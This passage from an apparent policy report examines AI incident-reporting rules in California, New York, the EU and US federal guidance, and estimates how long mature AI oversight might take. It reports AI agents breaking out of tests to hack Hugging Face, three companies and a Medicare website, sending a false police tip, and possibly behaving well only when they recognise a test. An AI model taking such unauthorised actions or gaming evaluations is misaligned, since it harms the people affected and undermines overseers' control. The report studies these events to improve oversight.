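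Under this definition, if thieves copied a company's most dangerous model, the company might not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt. Nineteenth-century British coroners faced a similar limit with boiler explosions. Fischer and Presta find that no AI break-out so far has clearly met California's definition. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same one.

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, also defends the approach but says California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. That condition is essential because the law will produce little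 evidence if it doesn't cover the most important incident of its first year.

The EU did better. After OpenAI notified the authorities, the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The AI Office's investigation partly answers the first criticism, since it shows that officials can investigate even when no rule requires it. But a company has less reason to volunteer its mistakes to an enforcement agency than to a crash investigator.

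The federal definition would have covered the attack easily. The warning signs that OpenAI staff saw in May would probably have counted as a control incident in their own right, though someone at the company would still have had to recognise them as one.

### Do shorter deadlines help?

Shorter reporting deadlines save less time than they seem to, because each one starts only when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. If it had then used all 15 days that California allows for reporting, the total would have been 87 days. New York's 72-hour deadline would have cut that to 75 days, or by about 14%.

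A 72-hour deadline would also have been too slow to protect the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic found its models' break-ins on 24 July, and the institute's tests began to go wrong the next day. The report would not have been due until 27 July, and it would have gone to a state office in New York.

Deadlines help more when a company knows about an incident and waits to report it. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked. A reporting deadline would have applied to these incidents only if the rule's definition of an incident covered them.

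### What reformers want to change

GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Developers should have to report near misses.
2. The rules should cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Independent experts should investigate sufficiently serious events.
4. It should be easier to trace an agent to its developer, which Hugging Face could not do when it first disclosed the attack.
5. Regulators should specify what data developers must keep.
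6. Governments should try out "safe harbours", which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Developers should have to plan a fix, someone should follow up, and the rest of the industry should hear the lessons.

The final recommendation may be the most valuable, because before both Three Mile Island and the 2025 collision in Washington, problems had been reported but not followed up.

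One reason to include near misses in the reporting rules is that incidents causing major harm may be rare. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern, but if they do, a rule that covered only major harm would collect less than one report for every hundred incidents. Less harmful incidents can still be informative. Developers learned a great deal from the 2026 break-ins, which caused little lasting damage.

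Wei and Heim also show why definitions need care. When American rules were vague about which documents carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects were related to safety, and in one case later recalled cars for the same defects. Some states' data-breach laws exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies then kept quiet even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. For the most serious AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a quick first notice that the company can correct and expand later, so it does not have to choose between reporting early and reporting accurately.

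Sidhu and colleagues identify a counting problem that better thresholds would not solve. Nobody has agreed whether one model making the same mistake in a thousand places counts as one incident or a thousand. Until regulators agree, they cannot combine their totals or tell whether a failure is becoming more common. The paper proposes a standard reporting template and guidelines for monitoring. It also cites a study of AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automatic monitors found the rest, so a system that relies only on developers' monitoring would miss many incidents.

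Developers see even less when other people run their models. Anyone can download an "open" model and run it privately, leaving the developer no logs to search. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe a University of Toronto experiment showing that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. New York's law covers models based on the money and computing power needed to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that a model's autonomy, its tools and where people use it are better guides to risk, and that reporting should extend to businesses that deploy models.

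Their argument is strong for agents that can spend money or control computers, but requiring every small business to report incidents would be costly and hard to enforce. Ordinary users are unlikely to report incidents to a regulator themselves. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority. A cheaper rule might require companies that sell AI services to pass on serious complaints.

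Voluntary reporting is the other model, and it works in American aviation through ASRS. When the Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS, however, only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would cooperate as airlines do, because they compete fiercely over technical secrets and have almost no unions to help run a scheme. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so the government can put pressure on each of them. Six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September that commits them to controls and audits.

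Insurance could add a financial reason to take part. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that AI companies jointly own an insurer, which would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. American nuclear utilities have a similar arrangement, and the experience at Peach Bottom suggests that an AI insurer would still need the backing of a regulator.

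Some politicians and companies have changed their positions since the attack. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). OpenAI had already disclosed its own failure, so a stricter law would mainly force its competitors to do the same. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

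### Lawsuits, competitors and attackers

A candid incident report covers what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer notes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let outsiders investigate. California's attorney general has since sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also sought documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in October. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they should disclose less about their own incidents.

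OpenAI might have faced the same lawsuit if it had kept quiet, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. A safe harbour for AI could also protect a company's report without protecting the company from lawsuits. In the same way, US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue and prove the facts in other ways.

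Fear of legal consequences can also improve safety. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. This supports keeping a compulsory system for serious harm alongside a protected one for near misses.

Companies that share information with competitors also have to consider antitrust law. The Associated Press reported that in September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the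 antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The lawsuit is about slowing development, which is much closer to a traditional antitrust problem than describing how a test went wrong. Companies could reduce the antitrust risk further by sending reports to a public body that shares the lessons with everyone, which requires no agreement between competitors. Pilots at competing American airlines have sent reports to NASA for 50 years.

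Secrecy is a harder problem when a report would show attackers what to do. Software makers usually fix a flaw before they describe it, but Wei and Heim note that developers cannot fix a model's behaviour as easily. Prompt injection still has no complete remedy, so waiting for one would delay publication indefinitely. A reporting body could instead send the details of an attack to developers privately and publish only its cause. Control incidents are less of a problem, because learning that a supposedly offline test had internet access helps other testers far more than criminals.

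Near-miss reporting could also produce more reports than anyone can study. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a month and the developer reports one in 10,000, or 12,000 a year. That number is manageable, since ASRS has received an average of more than 40,000 reports a year since 1976. But the record of a long AI run is far longer than a pilot's report, and AI tools still make mistakes when they read such records. To avoid the English hospitals' problem, the reporting body would need enough staff to choose a few revealing cases and study them properly.

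### Where each system is weakest

| Step | EU, general-purpose models | State laws | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Developers must track serious incidents | Mostly left to developers | Detailed advice on monitoring |
| Report it | Compulsory, but the definition is unclear | Compulsory only for extreme events | Voluntary, and includes near misses |
| Find the cause | Developer's analysis; AI Office may investigate | No independent investigation required | Developer's analysis |
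| Tell others at risk | No routine sharing | In California, an anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Advice to share information publicly |
| Fix it and check the fix | AI Office can ask for changes | No routine follow-up | Developer checks its own controls before restarting |

In the states, the weakest step is reporting, which legislators could improve a great deal by changing one definition. In the EU, the weakest step is passing lessons to other developers. The federal guidance covers every step on paper, but its weakest is the final check, because nobody outside the company has to confirm that the fix works. The federal system is also unfinished, as NIST in November still listed information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

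Private reports to a regulator could even slow learning if companies treated them as a substitute for publishing. Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had published an account of the Hugging Face attack. A confidential report to California or EU regulators would not have prompted that search unless an official had quickly passed the warning on.

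## How long might mature oversight of AI take?

The reporting rules of 2026 cover only part of AI oversight. To estimate when the whole system might mature, people need signs of maturity that outsiders can check, because any company or regulator can claim its own oversight is good.

### What would maturity look like?

Under mature oversight, new classes of serious failure should be rare, and less than one a year is a reasonable threshold. One year without a new class would not show that this threshold had been met, because by the 3/p rule the true rate could still be nearly three a year. Ruling out a rate above one a year with 95% confidence takes three years without a new class, and those years count only if people keep searching as hard as before. The count also depends on how investigators define a class. The break-ins, the false police tip and the visa applications of 2026 could be three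 classes, or a single class in which agents act on the real world during training or tests.

Systems that pass a good standard should later cause less harm than systems that fail it. AI tests can stop predicting harm because developers can train a model to score well without making it any better for its users. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explored one remedy, keeping a test's questions and their weighting secret, in a simulated market of six AI developers. With secrecy, the gap between scores and users' satisfaction narrowed on most tests but widened on a few. Real developers may behave differently, but the result is a reason to compare scores with later incidents instead of trusting a test because it is secret.

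An average score can also hide how often an agent fails. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), a group of researchers including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wants developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

Evaluators with the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors document their methods well enough for someone else to repeat the work, but notes that the field has no generally accepted, detailed criteria. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes a small test of agreement. Ansari rated how close 20 methods of controlling running AI systems were to practical use, and a second person rated seven of them, giving the same rating as Ansari for five. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Two evaluators would have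 to agree about 30 times in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that they disagree less than one time in ten.

Confidentiality makes such checks harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but a second evaluator could not properly check them from the published version.

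Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to expire when the conditions they depend on change. They describe four levels of assurance, the top two of which are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

### Do the older delays apply to AI?

| Failure | Discovery lag | Codification lag | Adoption lag |
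|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers on US passenger steamboats | 29 years | 16 years | Probably 1 to 2 years |
| US boilers on land | About 32 years | 78 years | Unknown |
| British factory boilers | About 36 years | 46 to 66 years | About 30 years for private inspection to reach half |
| Metal fatigue in the Comet's cabin | About 2 years | About 2 years | Unknown |
| Thalidomide's birth defects | 4 years | About 1 year to a US law | Unknown |
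| 462 withdrawn drugs (medians) | 8 years to first report | 6 years to first withdrawal | Only 43 withdrawn worldwide |
| US front airbags | 6 to 9 years | 4 to 6 years | 7 years from the 2000 rule to all new vehicles |
| Buffer overflows | Short | Unknown | More than 50 years and incomplete |
| Prompt injection | About 2 years | About 1 year | No complete remedy to adopt |

The short lags mostly come from cases where one authority could keep a product out of use, as the British government did with the Comet. The lag was often decades when thousands of factory owners or programmers had to change what they did and nobody could make them.

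Some critics think comparing AI with earlier technologies is misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and collects objections from critics such as Kaushik, Stewart, and Klyman and Piliero. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also software, which inspectors cannot easily detect, and private companies do much of the development. Experts disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Most of these objections also apply to comparisons with boilers and airliners. If safety lessons are specific to a design, as Downer argues, they may also be harder to build up for AI, because an inspector in 1860 examined much the same kind of boiler as in 1850, while an AI evaluator may never see the same model twice.

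Hatz disagrees with the critics, arguing that people can use an analogy to find useful concepts, warn against policies that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if the two technologies are not very similar. But Hatz also notes that AI may change so fast that the most relevant comparison shifts before researchers finish studying it.

The critics are right that no row of the table is a forecast for AI. Some differences even favour AI, since a developer can change every copy of a model it hosts at once, whereas a safer car design spreads only as owners replace their cars. The table is more useful as a list of obstacles. With AI, as with earlier technologies, people have to recognise a failure, agree on a remedy and get others to use it.

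### Will institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit the speed of that transformation more than the pace of technical progress will. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

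Judging by earlier technologies, institutions take years or decades to change. Better information does not always speed this up. Programmers have kept writing buffer overflows for half a century after learning about them. An AI system could draft a safety standard in an afternoon, but companies would still dispute its scope, officials would have to answer their objections, and courts could review the result.

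Institutions sometimes move quickly. US agencies published guidance on AI control incidents about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. But the guidance was voluntary, so it avoided most of the arguments that slow down binding rules.

Kapoor and colleagues consider whether these delays could be shortened. They accept that clinical trials could hold up drugs that AI helps to discover, but ask whether testing on computers could make trials faster. The same question applies to safety rules. Public comment and court review protect people from bad rules, so removing them would weaken that protection, but a regulator could save time by writing a rule's definitions and reporting forms before an emergency.

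### Can heavy use and good records speed up learning?

The case for much faster learning starts with advantages that no earlier industry had. People use AI on a huge scale, developers can keep complete logs, and investigators can rerun a model from the moment before it went wrong. AI can also go through records that would take people years to read. Brundage and colleagues support part of this view, since they want auditors to automate procedures where possible and monitor fast-changing systems continuously.

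The discovery formula, 3/(pd), shows how much heavy use could help when a failure occurs at rate p and people recognise it at rate d. Suppose a model handles a billion runs a day, its developer replaces it after 180 days, and a given failure is equally likely in every run. The table shows how long people would need for a 95% chance of recognising the failure at least once.

| How often the failure occurs | If people recognise 1 in 10 | If people recognise 1 in 1,000 |
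|---|---|---|
| Once in a million runs | 43 minutes | 3 days |
| Once in a billion runs | 30 days | About 8 years |

In the worst case, the failure would occur about 180 times before the developer replaced the model, with only a 16% chance that anyone had recognised it. If later models had the same fault, people could keep accumulating evidence, but it would take about 17 models to reach a 95% chance of discovery. If the next model had a different rare fault, the search would start again.

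Better recognition would cut the eight years to 30 days. The developer would need 100 billion runs a day to get the same improvement from heavier use.

A billion ordinary conversations may also contain no evidence about the failure that matters. Conversations about recipes, for example, would never have shown what agents might do during a hacking exercise.

Replaying an incident helps more with explaining a failure than with noticing it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of replays of one scenario, so two replays would give a 96% chance of seeing that action again. But investigators knew to replay that scenario only because someone had already noticed the original incident.

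AI's help with analysis is uneven too. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Searching logs for a known kind of break-in is much easier to check than deciding which dangers to test for, so AI will probably speed up log searches first. Human evaluators will still do much of the judging for now.

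### How do evaluators gain experience?

AI evaluators lack much of what helps other experts develop good judgement. Surgeons pass the riskiest stage of learning keyhole gallbladder surgery within roughly 30 to 50 operations, or about a year's work. If a thorough AI evaluation takes six weeks, an evaluator can do eight or nine a year, so doing 50 will take about six years.

The models will change during those six years. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a developer would release about 29 more models in six years. Evaluators also get poor feedback, because one who wrongly approves a model finds out only if the model later causes an incident that somebody notices and traces back to it.

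Evaluators could practice faster on old incidents. An evaluator could read the records of an incident up to a certain point, predict what the agent would do next or identify the danger, and compare the answer with what happened. At two cases a week, a course of 50 cases would take about six months. METR's collection of 44 incidents is almost large enough for this, if developers would share the records. Nobody knows how much of the skill gained this way would carry over to newer models, so trainers would need to keep adding recent cases.

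There is also a shortage of independent people to train. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in the leading AI companies, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. They would bar experts only from leading audits of companies whose shares they own, and would require other team members to disclose their holdings.

### How fast is the technology moving?

A *time horizon* measures an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures that length by the time a human expert would need, so an agent with a 50% time horizon of five hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on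 METR's tasks, which are largely software work.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 2.5 months |
| Doubling of METR's time horizon | About 3.6 months |
| AI that can replace the best human AI researchers (AI Futures Project forecast) | During 2027 |
| Fastest US workplace safety standard, 1981–2010 | 15 months |
| Average US workplace safety standard, 1981–2010 | More than 7 years |
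| 50 thorough evaluations by one person | About 6 years |

If the trend held, AI time horizons would double about four times, growing about 18-fold, between the start of work on even the fastest workplace standard and its publication.

The speed of this trend is better established than its meaning. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves were much less certain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore does not mean steady progress in ability.

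Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark implied that OpenAI's systems could handle tasks 33 times as long as they actually could, and Google's 41 times as long. Regulators may therefore have more time than the trend suggests before AI can do whole jobs unsupervised. This is less reassuring about safety, because the agents that caused the 2026 incidents could not do most of a researcher's job.

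The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, expects much less time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that during 2027 a company would probably start to prefer automated researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

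These forecasts could change again soon. Lifland and colleagues revised them largely because METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, but less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive model. A surprise that big is a good reason to update a forecast, but also to doubt that anyone can predict this process to within a year.

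Developers can slow down too. According to news reports listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), in late November Anthropic delayed training its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, while OpenAI called for a slower pace without giving details. Fourteen days, about an eighth of METR's doubling time, may be long enough to investigate an alarm but is far too short to write a standard.

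### What if the first failure cannot be undone?

People can learn from a failure only if someone survives it and still has the power to change things. If people recognise only one failure in ten, they will miss nine, on average, before they recognise one. That is tolerable when the failures are wrong answers about recipes, but it would be disastrous if any one of the nine could cause people to lose control permanently.

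Lifland and colleagues therefore want developers to pause, or at least slow down substantially, before they build AI that can replace their best researchers. They say companies are not on track to align such a system, or make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If companies then used a misaligned system to design its successors, people might not get a chance to correct the mistake. Brundage and colleagues share part of this concern, writing that independent scrutiny began only after major disasters in many industries and that avoiding the greatest dangers of AI will take more foresight.

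Kapoor and colleagues think alignment should be one of many defences, and they call resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, the most neglected. A hospital that can run without its computers is safer whether they fail because of a bug, a criminal or a misaligned AI. Resilience can therefore make some otherwise catastrophic failures recoverable, even if nobody predicted their cause.

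Milder failures, such as the 2026 break-ins, may also give a warning. But a warning helps only if someone acts on it, as Three Mile Island showed. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test might also give no warning.

Resilience and early warnings reduce the danger without removing it, and resilience depends on slow institutions. The case for caution holds if there is a real chance that a dangerous system will arrive before people know how to control it, even if the 2027 forecasts are wrong. Rules that anticipate failures will get some things wrong, as France's boiler rules did when they required unreliable fusible plates. The safest precautions to adopt early are therefore those that work against many causes of failure. For example, keeping test systems off the internet prevents many kinds of break-in, whatever the agent's reasons for attempting them.

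### A rough timeline

The following estimate is this report's own calculation, not a published forecast. It adds the time taken by four steps for a group of failures in AI systems now in use, assuming each step starts when the previous one ends.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 months | 2 years | Fast: within the range for the 2026 incidents. Slow: prompt injection |
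| Explain | 3 months | 2 years | Fast: the UK AI Security Institute's investigation. Slow: an assumption, since nobody has traced the 2026 behaviour to its cause in training |
| Codify | 12 months | 7 years | Fast: prompt injection. Slow: the average US workplace standard |
| Adopt | 6 months | 5 years | Fast: an assumption based on the small number of leading developers. Slow: the low end of Ansari's range for controls that still need research |
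| Total | 2 years | 16 years | |

Writing the standard takes longest in both cases, at half the total in the fast case and 44% in the slow one. Adoption could take longer than the table suggests if the remedy has to work against a determined opponent. Ansari found that 15 of the 20 control methods already had a basis in commercial technology, but rated none of them adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that was running the AI itself.

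Better reporting would mainly shorten the first two steps. If it halved both, it would save three months in the fast case and two years in the slow one, an eighth of the total in each. Removing both steps completely would save only a quarter, and halving the time it takes to write standards would save nearly as much. Reporting might also speed up the later steps indirectly, because a public account of a serious incident gives officials and companies a reason to act. Regulators could save more time by starting on a rule before anyone fully understands the cause, as they did with the boiler pressure test.

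One pass through the four steps would not produce mature oversight, because fixes and new capabilities would expose other failures. Suppose maturity takes a second pass of the same length, as well as three quiet years after people notice the last new class of failure. In the fast case, people would notice the second group of failures after 27 months, and the quiet years would end in early 2032, about five years from now. In the slow case, the second pass would end in 2058. Both dates depend on these assumptions, and two passes may not be enough.

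Oversight might never mature if new kinds of failure keep arriving. By Little's law, the average number of unresolved problems equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the average number of years each takes to resolve. If four new classes of serious failure appear every year and each takes two years to resolve, about eight will be unresolved at any time. If each takes 16 years, the backlog will eventually settle at about 64. Developers could reduce the backlog by changing their systems less often or less drastically, even if regulators became no faster.

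The estimate also leaves out failures that reports cannot reveal, such as subtle errors that users never recognise and many problems in privately run open models. A dangerous ability may first appear in a model more capable than any now in use. If the first serious failure is irreversible, even an immediate report will come too late.
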